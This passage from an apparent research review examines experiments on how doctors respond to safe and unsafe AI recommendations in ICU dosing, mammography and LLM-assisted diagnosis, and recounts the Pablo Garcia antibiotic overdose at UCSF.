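Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, measured how the AI Clinician's real recommendations affected doctors' prescriptions. They asked 86 intensive care doctors to read patient records on a computer and set hourly rates for fluid and vasopressor. After four practice cases, each doctor prescribed for 12 patients, some under each of four conditions. In one, the doctor saw only the record. In the others, the screen also showed the range of doses other doctors had given similar patients, the AI's dose, or the AI's dose with an explanation. Different doctors saw the same patient under different conditions, so the researchers could compare their doses.

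| Information added to the record | Difference in fluid dose | Difference in vasopressor dose |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 ml/h | 0.04 mcg/kg/min |
| AI dose | 90 ml/h | 0.05 mcg/kg/min |
| AI dose with explanation | 85 ml/h | 0.05 mcg/kg/min |

Only the differences in the two AI conditions were statistically significant. The figures are absolute differences from the doses of doctors who saw only the record, so an increase of 50 ml/h counts the same as a decrease of 50 ml/h. Part of each figure is ordinary variation, because two groups of doctors would differ somewhat by this measure even if the extra information had no effect. The peers' doses differed in size from the AI's, so the results do not establish that doctors trust software more than they trust colleagues.

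Adding an explanation made no substantial difference. The explanation listed the five features that best matched the patient to the typical member of the assigned state. Doctors could see from this why the software had put the patient in that state, but not why the dose was the best one for that state. Some doctors said the listed features did not seem physiologically plausible.

The doctors' enthusiasm for AI did not predict how closely they followed it, and their experience was at most very weakly associated with following its advice on vasopressors. But nobody in this experiment had identified which recommendations were bad, so a doctor who moved towards the AI's dose may have improved the treatment or made it worse.

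### Unsafe doses on a simulated ward

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) gave 38 doctors AI advice that the researchers had designed to be safe or unsafe. The doctors had between a few months and many years of intensive care experience. Each reviewed six simulated patients in a hospital simulation suite, with a mannequin in the bed, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse.

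The doctor examined the patient, chose doses of fluid and noradrenaline for the next hour, and said whether they needed a senior colleague's opinion (or a second opinion, if they were senior themselves). A large screen then showed the AI's recommendation with explanations, and the doctor answered the same questions again. Finally, the doctor said whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically. This question separated advice that the doctor merely disagreed with from advice that seemed dangerous.

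The researchers had written all of the recommendations themselves, though the doctors learned this only afterwards. Each doctor received safe advice for four of six patients and unsafe advice for the other two. The unsafe advice was an extreme underdose or overdose of one or both drugs. One unsafe recommendation was to sharply increase the vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure was already high and whose heart valves were infected and leaking. The advice for the first patient was always safe, so that the doctors would begin with some trust in the system. Of the 228 trials, 76 had unsafe advice.

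| Advice | Doctors | Stopped | Stopped or referred to a senior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | All | 83% | 92% |
| Unsafe | Less than 5 years' experience | 79% | 94% |
| Unsafe | 5 years or more | 83% | 91% |
| Safe | All | 29% | Not reported |

The doctors stopped about 63 of the 76 unsafe doses, asked for a senior opinion on about seven others, and did neither for the remaining six. In their abstract, Festor and colleagues say that 92% of clinicians rejected unsafe advice, compared with 29% for safe advice. The two figures aren't comparable, because only the 92% includes requests for a senior opinion. Doctors asked for a senior opinion in 36% of trials after safe advice, so the equivalent figure for safe advice is between 36% and 65%, depending on how often they both stopped the dose and asked for help.

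Doctors also asked for help in 40% of trials before seeing the AI's advice. This rose to 57% after unsafe advice, so some doctors were responding to it, but others probably wanted help with the patient anyway. Festor and colleagues assume that a senior doctor would most likely have rejected the unsafe dose. A senior as reliable as the senior participants would still have accepted about one of the seven referred doses. On a real night shift, the doctor might also have to wait for the senior to arrive.

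Juniors and seniors did not differ significantly in how often they stopped unsafe doses. Juniors asked for a second opinion much more often (70% compared with 28%), which brought their combined rate of stopping the dose or asking for a second opinion slightly above the seniors'. Festor and colleagues suggest that some tools may be suitable for junior doctors only if they can get senior advice. The 94% figure also depends on doctors being able to get that advice.

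For one of the two unsafe recommendations, the nurse then made three scripted attempts to change the doctor's decision. The doctor kept the original decision in 95% of these trials. The nurse persuaded two doctors, both junior, to let through an unsafe dose they had decided to stop, which shows that a second person at the bedside can lead a doctor to reverse a correct decision. Two cases are too few for a reliable rate, and a colleague whom the doctor had known for years might be more persuasive than a researcher with a script.

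### Moving part of the way towards a bad dose

A doctor can stop an unsafe dose and still be influenced by it. Festor and colleagues measured this by comparing each doctor's doses before and after the advice:

influence = (final dose − initial dose) / (advised dose − initial dose).

An influence score of 0 means the doctor ignored the advice, and a score of 1 means the doctor accepted it completely. Suppose a doctor first chooses 100 ml/h of fluid, sees a recommendation of 300 ml/h and settles on 150 ml/h. The doctor has moved 50 ml/h of the 200 ml/h difference, so the influence is 0.25. If the recommendation had been 900 ml/h, the same influence would have produced a final dose of 300 ml/h. The doctor might therefore be willing to stop the 900 ml/h dose but still prescribe three times the original amount.

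Festor and colleagues found that influence did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. It could still have differed, especially as the measure becomes erratic when the first dose is close to the advised one. A doctor who starts at 100, is advised to give 110 and moves to 120 scores 2. Still, the average changes in dose suggest that stopping an unsafe recommendation did not remove its effect. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) separately report how far the final doses were from the advice for the 19 doctors in the same experiment who had usable eye-tracking data.

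| | Safe advice | Unsafe advice |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in fluid dose | 80 ml/h | 40 ml/h |
| Final distance from advised fluid dose | 171 ml/h | 155 ml/h |
| Average change in vasopressor dose | 0.01 mcg/kg/min | 0.08 mcg/kg/min |
| Final distance from advised vasopressor dose | 0.04 mcg/kg/min | 0.30 mcg/kg/min |

If all the changes were towards the advice, doctors moved roughly a fifth of the way to the advised vasopressor dose, whether the advice was safe or unsafe. For fluid, they moved about a third of the way to a safe dose and a fifth of the way to an unsafe one. These are rough estimates, because the changes come from all 38 doctors and the distances to the advised doses come from 19.

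Festor and colleagues say that unsafe advice had less influence than safe advice, probably because it was further from what doctors usually do. This fits the fluid doses, which changed half as much after unsafe advice as after safe advice, but the vasopressor doses changed eight times as much. That vasopressor change, 0.08 mcg/kg/min, is twice the average distance between one doctor's first dose and the group's mean. The unsafe fluid advice was also not especially far from the doctors' own doses, so most of the danger seems to have been in the vasopressor advice.

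The average may hide a difference between doctors who asked for a second opinion and those who did not. In at least one scenario, unsafe advice clearly shifted the whole group's vasopressor doses, but the shift was not apparent among doctors who had not asked for one. The doctors whom the advice influenced most therefore tended to be those who wanted help, which would protect patients if the help came before the drug was given.

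Doctors also accept parts of genuine advice. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman and colleagues watched as 24 intensive care clinicians thought aloud while using the AI Clinician's recommendations on real patient cases. Some ignored the advice, some relied on it, and some accepted or rejected each recommendation as a whole. Others negotiated, the researchers' term for following one part and changing or delaying another, such as accepting the fluid but not the vasopressor. A hospital that records only whether a doctor accepted or overrode a recommendation would miss this partial influence.

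### Where the doctors looked

The doctors in the simulation wore eye-tracking glasses, which recorded fixations, or pauses of the eye on one spot. Recordings from half of the doctors were unusable, mostly because the glasses could not follow their pupils reliably. The other 19 doctors made an average of 962 fixations on the AI screen when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe. Almost all of the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself.

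The doctors did not look significantly more at the chart, monitor or mannequin after seeing an unsafe dose than after seeing a safe one. Festor and colleagues take this to mean that the doctors did not go back to the patient's data to find out why the advice might be wrong. The doctors may not have needed to, since they had finished examining the patient only minutes earlier and could recognise an extreme dose from memory. Failing to look again could be much more harmful if the error were less obvious, such as a dose that was wrong only because of one laboratory result.

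The screen showed four explanations at once:

- a description in words of how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives, based on the Q-values
- the predicted change in short-term mortality after a change of dose
- the five patient features that contributed most to the recommendation
- the three past cases that had influenced the software most during training

Doctors did not look at the AI's explanations significantly more when its advice was unsafe. The average number of fixations was 94 with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, but Nagendran and colleagues acknowledge that 19 doctors were too few to detect a difference of this size. The doctors rated the explanations as useful overall, at 3.2 out of 4, though the explanation that showed past cases scored only 1.4. Their ratings were unrelated to how much they had looked at each explanation.

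The experiment was not a fair test of whether explanations can expose bad advice. Each patient's safe and unsafe doses came with the same explanations, which gave doctors little help in telling the two apart, and every group saw explanations. The results show only that doctors rejected most of the extreme doses without clearly paying extra attention to the explanations on the screen. Sivaraman and colleagues found that explanations of the AI Clinician's genuine advice made clinicians more confident but did not seem to change how often they agreed with it.

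### Why the doctors caught more errors than the students

The intensive care doctors let through 17% of the unsafe doses, while Lyell and colleagues' students missed 77.8% of the errors that their alert system failed to flag. The students' misses were omission errors, whereas the doctors made commission errors when they let through dangerous doses shown on the screen. A closer comparison is with the students' response to false alerts, which led them to withhold a safe medicine in 64.3% of scenarios, almost four times the doctors' rate.

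The error rates cannot explain this difference. A third of the AI recommendations shown to the doctors were unsafe, but the alerts shown to the students were wrong in half of the scenarios that included alerts, which should have made the students more suspicious than the doctors.

The size of the errors probably explains more. The researchers deliberately chose extreme doses, while the students' errors included drug interactions and duplicated therapies, which a prescriber could not recognise from the size of a dose. Other specialists who tried out the researchers' cases agreed with the safe and unsafe labels 93% of the time, so a few of the doses that doctors let through may reflect honest disagreement.

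*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) tested advice that was often poor but not extreme. The software, which was not the AI Clinician, found the 100 most similar past cases and recommended the treatment with the lowest mortality among them. The researchers gave 228 critical care physicians in the United States difficult written cases, each with 14 to 16 possible treatments for the next four hours. A panel of five specialists had rated every option.

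Without AI, the physicians chose a top-rated treatment in 47.1% of decisions. Those who saw a single recommended treatment did so in 56.3%, but the improvement was not statistically significant. Always following the recommendation would have led to a top-rated choice in only 31.8% of decisions. Physicians who saw the recommendation chose that treatment more often than unaided physicians did (26.8% compared with 8.0%), and the increase did not differ significantly between good and poor advice. However, when the advice was poor, many chose a treatment one step away from it, and these treatments were much more likely to be top-rated than those further away.

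Doctors thus seem good at recognising that an extreme dose is dangerous, but less good at adjusting how far they follow advice that is merely inferior. This is consistent with the simulation, where doctors stopped unsafe advice far more often than safe advice, although their influence scores did not differ significantly between the two. Partial acceptance can also help, because a doctor who moves part of the way towards poor advice may choose a better treatment than either the software's or their own initial choice.

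Expertise must explain some of the difference from the students, since doctors who set noradrenaline doses every week can recognise an absurd one. In the simulation, though, extra years of experience made little difference to whether doctors stopped unsafe advice. Perhaps a few months in intensive care are enough to learn to recognise an extreme dose, and longer experience helps only with less obvious errors.

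The instructions also differed. Festor and colleagues told the doctors that the AI had performed well on past data but that nobody had evaluated it on new patients as they were treated. The students heard that their alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and many did not check them as instructed. The doctors' briefing may have been more effective because it gave them a reason to doubt the system, but neither experiment varied the briefing, so its effect is unknown.

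The procedure in the simulation also encouraged checking. The doctors had to choose their own dose before seeing the AI's, so they always had something to compare it with. They then had to answer a direct question about whether to stop the AI's dose, while a researcher recorded their answers. They were under no time pressure and took a little over five minutes per patient. On a busy unit, a doctor might see the AI's recommendation before choosing a dose and confirm it between other tasks.

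The experiments differ in all these ways at once, so comparing them cannot show how much each difference contributed. An experiment that kept the simulated ward but used less extreme doses, or showed the AI's dose first, would help to separate the effects of these differences.

Unsafe advice would also be much rarer in practice than in either experiment. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, defined four hazardous decisions, such as giving the maximum vasopressor dose to a patient with high blood pressure. When they tested the AI Clinician on 984,269 points in past patients' records, it recommended one of these decisions at 20,079 of them, or about 2%. The human doctors had done so slightly more often, at 21,489. The doctors had given no vasopressor and little or no fluid in more than half the instances of very low blood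 pressure, so the same advice from an AI might not look unusual to them.

If 2% of recommendations were unsafe and doctors behaved as they did in the simulation, out of 1,000 recommendations they would stop about 17 of the 20 unsafe ones and 284 of the 980 safe ones. About 94% of the recommendations they stopped would be safe. As with false alerts, doctors would probably not keep stopping so many safe recommendations for long. No experiment has yet followed doctors long enough to measure how many unsafe doses they would then miss.

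## Experiments with wrong AI advice on diagnosis and treatment

Few researchers have tested how clinicians respond to wrong doses from an AI. More have run such experiments on diagnosis, often with newer systems, including the language models that doctors now consult. In both dosing and diagnosis, the lapse is that a doctor who could have reached the right answer fails to because the software gave a wrong answer or missed the problem.

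Doctors can check some of these errors more easily than others. A prescriber can look up a dose in a drug reference, and the intensive care doctors recognised most of the extreme doses from experience. A radiologist who doubts the software's reading of a mammogram can do little but look at the image again. Error rates from image reading may therefore overstate how often a prescriber would miss a dose that any reference shows to be wrong. They are probably a better guide to missed errors in doses that depend on judgment, such as the rate of a vasopressor.

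### Mammograms and chest X-rays

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from a purported AI. The radiologists used BI-RADS, a standard scale for suspicion of cancer. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 gave the wrong category.

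| Radiologists | Rated correctly, right suggestion | Rated correctly, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right, but the most experienced group did much better than the others when it was wrong. Long experience had made little difference in the intensive care simulation, but the doses there were extreme, whereas a BI-RADS category can be wrong by a single step.

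The gap between the two columns does not measure how much wrong suggestions lowered the radiologists' scores. Diagnostic Imaging reports that the researchers did not compare these results with those of radiologists reading without AI. Correct suggestions probably raised the scores in the first column, and the 12 mammograms in the second may have been harder to begin with.

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a pilot study published in July 2026 by Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham. Ten readers interpreted mammograms unaided and, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. For 14 cancers that the tool failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the tool. This drop of 32 percentage points is close to the 29-point increase in missed errors among medical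 students in the prescribing simulation when alerts were missing.

The readers did better with the tool on 14 normal mammograms that it had wrongly marked as suspicious, clearing 39% of them compared with 21% unaided. They were therefore not simply copying its marks. The unaided reading always came first, so both changes could also have occurred if readers had become more reluctant to call anything cancer by the second round. Eye tracking somewhat supports the idea that they searched less where the tool showed nothing, but the difference was small, with 0.44 fixations per second with the tool and 0.47 without it.

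Designers often propose explanations to help users spot a faulty model. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this idea with clinicians at hospitals in 13 US states in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. According to Physician's Weekly (2023), each clinician read nine written cases and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused the patient's respiratory failure. Two of the cases were presented without AI to establish a baseline. Some clinicians also saw image-based explanations, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced the model.

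A standard model with explanations raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points. Systematically biased models, which were wrong in a consistent way for certain patients, seriously reduced it. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the biased models' explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, but this did not help clinicians recover the lost accuracy.

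This is stronger evidence against relying on explanations than the intensive care simulation, because here the explanation revealed the fault to anyone who understood it. Clinicians presumably know that thin bones do not cause pneumonia, but they may not have understood that a highlighted bone meant the model was using it.

### Doctors trained to use language models

A 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each of the 44 doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside conventional resources. Half of the doctors received the recommendations unaltered, while the other half received a set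 in which the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six.

| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

Both differences are averages over all six cases, but the groups received the same good advice for three of them. If the groups did equally well on those three, the differences on the other three averaged about 28 points for the reasoning score and 37 for the top diagnosis. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on doctors who read a flawed recommendation was probably even larger.

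Every participant had taken the training course, so the trial does not show that the training was useless; untrained doctors might have done worse. The trial also had no group working without ChatGPT. A doctor who could not have diagnosed a case unaided would get it right with good advice and wrong with bad advice, which would widen the difference even though the bad advice had not overturned a correct diagnosis. The trial therefore shows that doctors with such training still do worse when some of the advice is wrong, but not that they would have done better without ChatGPT. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a later test of prompts intended to reduce the bias.

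### Citations that appear to support a wrong answer

Many medical language models now cite sources so that doctors can check their answers. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied how doctors use these citations. Their system, CORA, retrieves passages from dermatology guidelines and a textbook, then uses a language model to answer from those passages and cite them.

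Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, many of them on diagnosis or treatment. For each question, the physician chose an answer unaided, saw CORA's answer with its cited passages, rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and then kept or changed the original choice. The invitation did not mention that some of CORA's answers were wrong.

Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% over the 736 decisions. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Chanda and colleagues then used two measures of reliance, each restricted to cases in which following the advice could change whether the answer was right:

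- Relative AI reliance covers cases where the physician was wrong at first and the software was right. It is the share in which the physician switched to the software's answer, here 110 of 171, or 64.3%.
- Relative self-reliance covers cases where the physician was right at first and the software was wrong. It is the share in which the physician kept the original answer, here 31 of 48, or 64.6%.

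These physicians adopted 64% of the right advice when they had been wrong, but dropped about 35% of their right answers when the advice was wrong. A perfect user would have adopted all of the right advice and dropped no right answers. Someone who always deferred to the software would have done both every time, and someone who never changed an answer would have done neither. The physicians were better at telling good advice from bad than Goddard's general practitioners, who seem to have followed both at nearly the same rate.

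The physicians' own ratings of the citations split these results sharply.

| Physician's view of the citations | Right advice adopted | Wrong advice resisted |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None supports the answer | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When a citation seemed to support the advice, physicians adopted 77% of the right advice and 65% of the wrong advice, so they had lost most of their ability to tell the two apart. The citations can't have truly supported the wrong answers, but a passage can be about the right disease or drug without establishing the answer. A language model could make the same mistake when recommending a dose, by citing a real guideline that gives the dose for a different condition.

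Advice with an apparently supportive citation was still usually right. In the table's 144 cases of this kind, CORA was right in 121 and the physician in 23. Where no citation seemed supportive, CORA was right in 50 cases and the physician in 25. Physicians kept their right answers in 23 of those 25 cases (92%), but the same reluctance to accept unsupported advice led them to keep 33 wrong answers.

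The drop from 92% to 35% is based on only 48 decisions, and the 95% confidence intervals are wide (79% to 100% and 17% to 53%). Good and bad citations also were not assigned at random. Physicians who already doubted their first answer may have been more likely to see support in a passage, especially since they rated it after seeing CORA's answer. Measuring the citation's own effect would require an experiment that presents the same wrong answer with and without a plausible citation.

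### Estimates on a scale

Participants in most diagnostic experiments choose a category, but a dose is a quantity, and a clinician can move part of the way towards a wrong one. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) studied a task that resembles dosing in this respect. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first unaided and then two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. Half of the images in each round came with a ten-second countdown.

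The wrong estimates were real errors by a working AI model, which was highly accurate on about half of the images and substantially wrong on the rest. To count harmful changes, Rosbach and colleagues treated an estimate as correct if it was on the same side of 25% as the true value, because direct DNA sequencing needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells. An overestimate can lead a laboratory to run a genetic test on a sample with too few tumour cells, get a false negative and misdirect the patient's treatment.

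In 38 of the 560 assessments made with AI, an expert who had been right unaided gave the same wrong answer as the AI. In 29, an expert who had been wrong unaided gave the right answer when the AI's advice was right. By this count the advice did more harm than good, yet the experts' estimates were closer to the true percentages on average when they had the AI. Both can be true because a large improvement in an estimate may not change whether the answer is right, while a small change may make it wrong. If the true value is 28%, for example, moving from 45% to 32% may do the former and moving from 27% to 24% the latter.

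Time pressure did not increase the number of harmful changes, which was 19 both with and without the countdown. But the resulting estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown, compared with 19 without it. This difference would matter a great deal if the estimates were of a dose.

The researchers also measured how far each expert moved towards the AI's estimate, using a ratio much like the influence score in the intensive care simulation. The average was 0.51, or about halfway, with 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it. The intensive care doctors had moved roughly a fifth to a third of the way towards the advised doses. The pathologists' figure is probably inflated, because people's estimates vary over two weeks even without advice, and any change counts as movement towards the AI in this ratio. No group made both sets of estimates unaided, so some of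 the 38 harmful changes may also be ordinary variation.

### When patients' outcomes contradict the software

In most of these experiments, doctors never learned whether the advice had been right. In practice they see whether their patients recover, which might eventually reveal a faulty system. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this possibility in two online experiments with 223 physicians in total.

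Each physician treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The physician saw the label, decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels meant nothing, because the drug worked equally well in both groups in the first experiment and did not work at all in the second.

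| | Effective drug (105 physicians) | Useless drug (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with drug / without drug | 70% / 20% | 70% / 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89.3% | 78.3% |
| "Less sensitive" patients treated | 55.7% | 36.8% |
| Judged effectiveness, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Judged effectiveness, "less sensitive" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct judgment (0–100 scale) | 50 | 0 |

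The physicians' own decisions could make the false labels look true. At the treatment rates in the first experiment, about 65% of "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with about 48% of the others, only because more of the first group got an effective drug. A physician who compared the groups' recovery rates without accounting for treatment would conclude that the AI was right. A dosing model that wrongly marked some patients as unlikely to benefit from a drug could appear correct in the same way.

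The second experiment needs another explanation, since 70% of patients recovered whether or not they were treated. Physicians' ratings for the "highly sensitive" group were close to 70 in both experiments. Many physicians may have reported how often treated patients recovered, without subtracting how often untreated patients did. That mistake in judging the drug is separate from trusting the AI, but the label still lowered the ratings for the other group by about 20 points.

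Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the labels may have been reasonable. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, and nobody told them whether the AI had been validated. They had also reported their profession themselves on a recruitment website. The effect may not depend on AI, because the same researchers had earlier found it in members of the public with labels that were not attributed to an AI.

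### Why the rates range from a few per cent to most cases

Published figures for how often AI misleads doctors range from 7%, in Rosbach and colleagues' study, to 80%, the share of mammograms with wrong AI suggestions that inexperienced readers rated incorrectly in Dratsch and colleagues' study. Much of this range comes from how researchers count. Chanda and colleagues report enough detail to calculate nearly the whole range from a single group of physicians.

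| What is counted | Cases | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers dropped after wrong advice, out of all decisions | 17 of 736 | 2% |
| The same, out of decisions with wrong advice | 17 of 92 | 18% |
| The same, out of right first answers that met wrong advice | 17 of 48 | 35% |
| The same, where a citation seemed supportive | 15 of 23 | 65% |
| Wrong final answers, out of decisions with wrong advice | 61 of 92 | 66% |

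The first row uses 17 harmful changes, not 23, because the other six followed correct advice and so had some other cause. Rosbach and colleagues' 7%, like the 2% in that row, is a share of all decisions. Both figures, and the 6–11% in Goddard's review, depend on how often the software is wrong. If CORA had been wrong half the time instead of one time in eight, and the physicians had behaved the same way, the 2% would have been about 9%. Rosbach and colleagues note that their rate matches Goddard's range, but this may be a coincidence.

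The last row corresponds to Dratsch and colleagues' 80%. It includes people who would have been wrong anyway, and only a record of their first answers can separate them out. CORA's physicians had such a record:

| | CORA right (644 decisions) | CORA wrong (92 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Physician correct before advice | 73% | 52% |
| Physician correct after advice | 90% | 34% |

The physicians' final answers were 56 points more accurate after right advice than after wrong advice. Of that gap, 21 points existed before they saw any advice, because the software tended to fail on questions that physicians also found hard. Right advice then widened the gap by 17 points and wrong advice by 18. A study that recorded only the final answers could not have separated these effects. Harder cases may also explain part of the gap in the mammography experiment, although its researchers chose which suggestions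 would be wrong, so those cases need not have been harder.

Recording a first answer may also make doctors more careful, as in the intensive care simulation, so these studies may understate how often doctors make mistakes when the advice appears first. The 35% in the table is the most useful single measure of susceptibility in CORA's study, but it applies to physicians who had already committed to an answer.

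### Accuracy overall and susceptibility to wrong advice

Like Goddard's general practitioners, the physicians who used CORA became more accurate overall even though wrong advice sometimes misled them. They would have gained more by trusting the software more, since CORA was right in 87.5% of the decisions and they finished at 82.6%. As in the break-even calculation for prescribing alerts, ignoring good advice caused more errors than following bad advice. Accepting all of the right advice would have corrected another 61 answers, while resisting all of the wrong advice would have saved another 17.

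Other doctors have gained even less from a good model. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a randomised trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 92%.

The contrast between the two measures is clearest in mammography, where a large trial has followed real patients. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises the MASAI trial, which randomised about 106,000 women in Sweden to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds, some of which a radiologist might have missed, were no more common with AI (1.55 versus 1.76 per 1,000). Radiologists in the trial may well have overlooked some cancers because the AI did not flag them, as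 Chen's readers did, but the AI helped them find more than enough others to make up for it. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

Overall results can also improve while some patients fare worse. Jabbour and colleagues' biased models made errors for identifiable groups, such as people over 80. If a hospital used such a model and few of its patients were over 80, average accuracy could rise while those patients received worse diagnoses. A dosing model that erred only for patients with failing kidneys could similarly harm them while improving the average, and the hospital would have to measure that group separately to detect the problem.

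## Case histories and incident reports of missed dosing errors

Detailed histories of missed dosing errors are scarce because someone in the hospital has to notice the wrong dose and then work out how everyone missed it. Researchers who run an experiment already know which advice was wrong, usually because they planted it. One of the fullest histories concerns Pablo Garcia, a teenager who took 38½ antibiotic tablets instead of one at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) in 2013. Robert Wachter, a physician at UCSF, talked to the staff involved and described the case in his book *The Digital Doctor*.

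### The overdose of Pablo Garcia

Garcia was 16 and had a rare genetic disease that affects the bowels. According to The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016), he came in for a routine colonoscopy and should have taken a single dose of Septra, a common antibiotic, with his other medicines that night.

The error began when the order for Garcia's Septra was entered in milligrams per kilogram of body weight instead of milligrams. The hospital's ordering software used that unit by default for patients under 40 kg, according to EyeWorld, a magazine for eye surgeons. EyeWorld reports that a pharmacist prescribed the drug, but in the passage it quotes from Wachter, the admitting physician signed the order.

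The arithmetic is easy to check. A double-strength tablet contains 160 mg of trimethoprim, one of the drug's two active ingredients, according to the manufacturer's label, Pfizer's *SEPTRA*. An order for 160 mg is therefore an order for one tablet. With the unit changed, the same number means

160 mg/kg × 38.5 kg = 6,160 mg = 38.5 tablets.

Garcia's weight is inferred from the number of tablets ordered. An order for one tablet's worth of drug per kilogram yields as many tablets as the patient weighs in kilograms, whatever the tablet's strength. He therefore weighed about 38.5 kg, which fits the 40 kg threshold. If he had weighed two kilograms more, the order form would presumably have opened in milligrams, and the same keystrokes would have ordered one tablet instead of 38½.

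Human-factors researchers call this a mode error, in which someone acts as though a device were in one setting when it is in another. It can happen to users who do not particularly trust the software, so complacency is not needed to explain it.

A correct alert then appeared, but the physician had alert fatigue. Wachter, quoted in EyeWorld, explains that the physician had dozens of unfinished tasks and more sick children to see, and assumed the warning was just another annoying one.

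*The Pharmacist*, a chapter of Wachter's book, describes the next check on the order. Benjamin Chan was responsible for reviewing and approving all medication orders for the children's service that afternoon. The hospital did not let an order go to the nurse on the doctor's electronic signature alone. Chan approved this one. His signature doesn't show whether he was complacent, tired of warnings, or thinking about another patient.

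The approved order went to a dispensing robot, which UCSF had installed in 2010 for $7 million. According to Wachter's account, reproduced on Nicholas Carr's blog Rough Type, the robot collected the tablets, sealed them in barcoded packets and put them on half a dozen plastic rings for delivery to the ward. Chan told Wachter that the hospital had dropped the pharmacist's check of the robot's work because the machine was so expensive and so accurate.

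The robot accurately packed what the order specified, but a person checking its work might also have questioned the order. Removing that check is the step that best fits the definition of complacency, since the hospital stopped monitoring a machine because it believed the machine was reliable. But no individual's attention lapsed. Managers made the decision in advance, and it applied to every order.

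Carr thinks a pharmacist or technician would almost certainly have noticed something was wrong. That seems likely, because 38 tablets in the hand are more striking than a number on a screen, but Chan had already approved the number.

The packets reached Brooke Levitt, a nurse who had worked at the hospital for ten months. According to GBH, the Boston public broadcaster, the dose seemed large to her. She thought of asking the head nurse, who was busy, but decided not to. She scanned the barcode on the first packet, and the screen confirmed a dose of 39 pills (GBH rounds up the half tablet). Levitt wondered whether Garcia was in a research programme. Then she unwrapped the tablets, which filled half a cup, and gave them to him.

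The scan could not resolve Levitt's doubt, because she doubted the order itself. She relied on the scan instead of asking a colleague, which is automation bias, and giving the tablets was a commission error. Carr also attributes the error to automation bias and adds that the sealed, barcoded packaging gave the dose a computer's authority. Levitt was not complacent in the strict sense, because she looked at the dose and worried about it. The technology was not the only influence on her, since a nurse in her first year at a hospital may hesitate to interrupt a busy superior whatever the screen shows.

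Staff discovered the overdose only when Garcia complained of anxiety, mild confusion and tingling so strong that he felt numb all over, according to The Hospitalist. He had a grand mal seizure and stopped breathing hours after taking the tablets, but he survived.

No learned model was involved. The chain consisted of a default unit, a multiplication, a fixed dose check, a robot and a barcode scanner, and each worked as designed. The case is therefore evidence about how people treat conventional software rather than an example of an AI-driven dosing error. It also counts against relying on clinicians' attention, since a hard limit on the total dose would have stopped the order however distracted they were.

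Wachter still believes that technology makes care safer on balance. He told GBH that he would avoid a hospital without electronic records, barcodes and "smart" pumps, but also one that had only just installed a new computer system.

### Other overdoses and their causes

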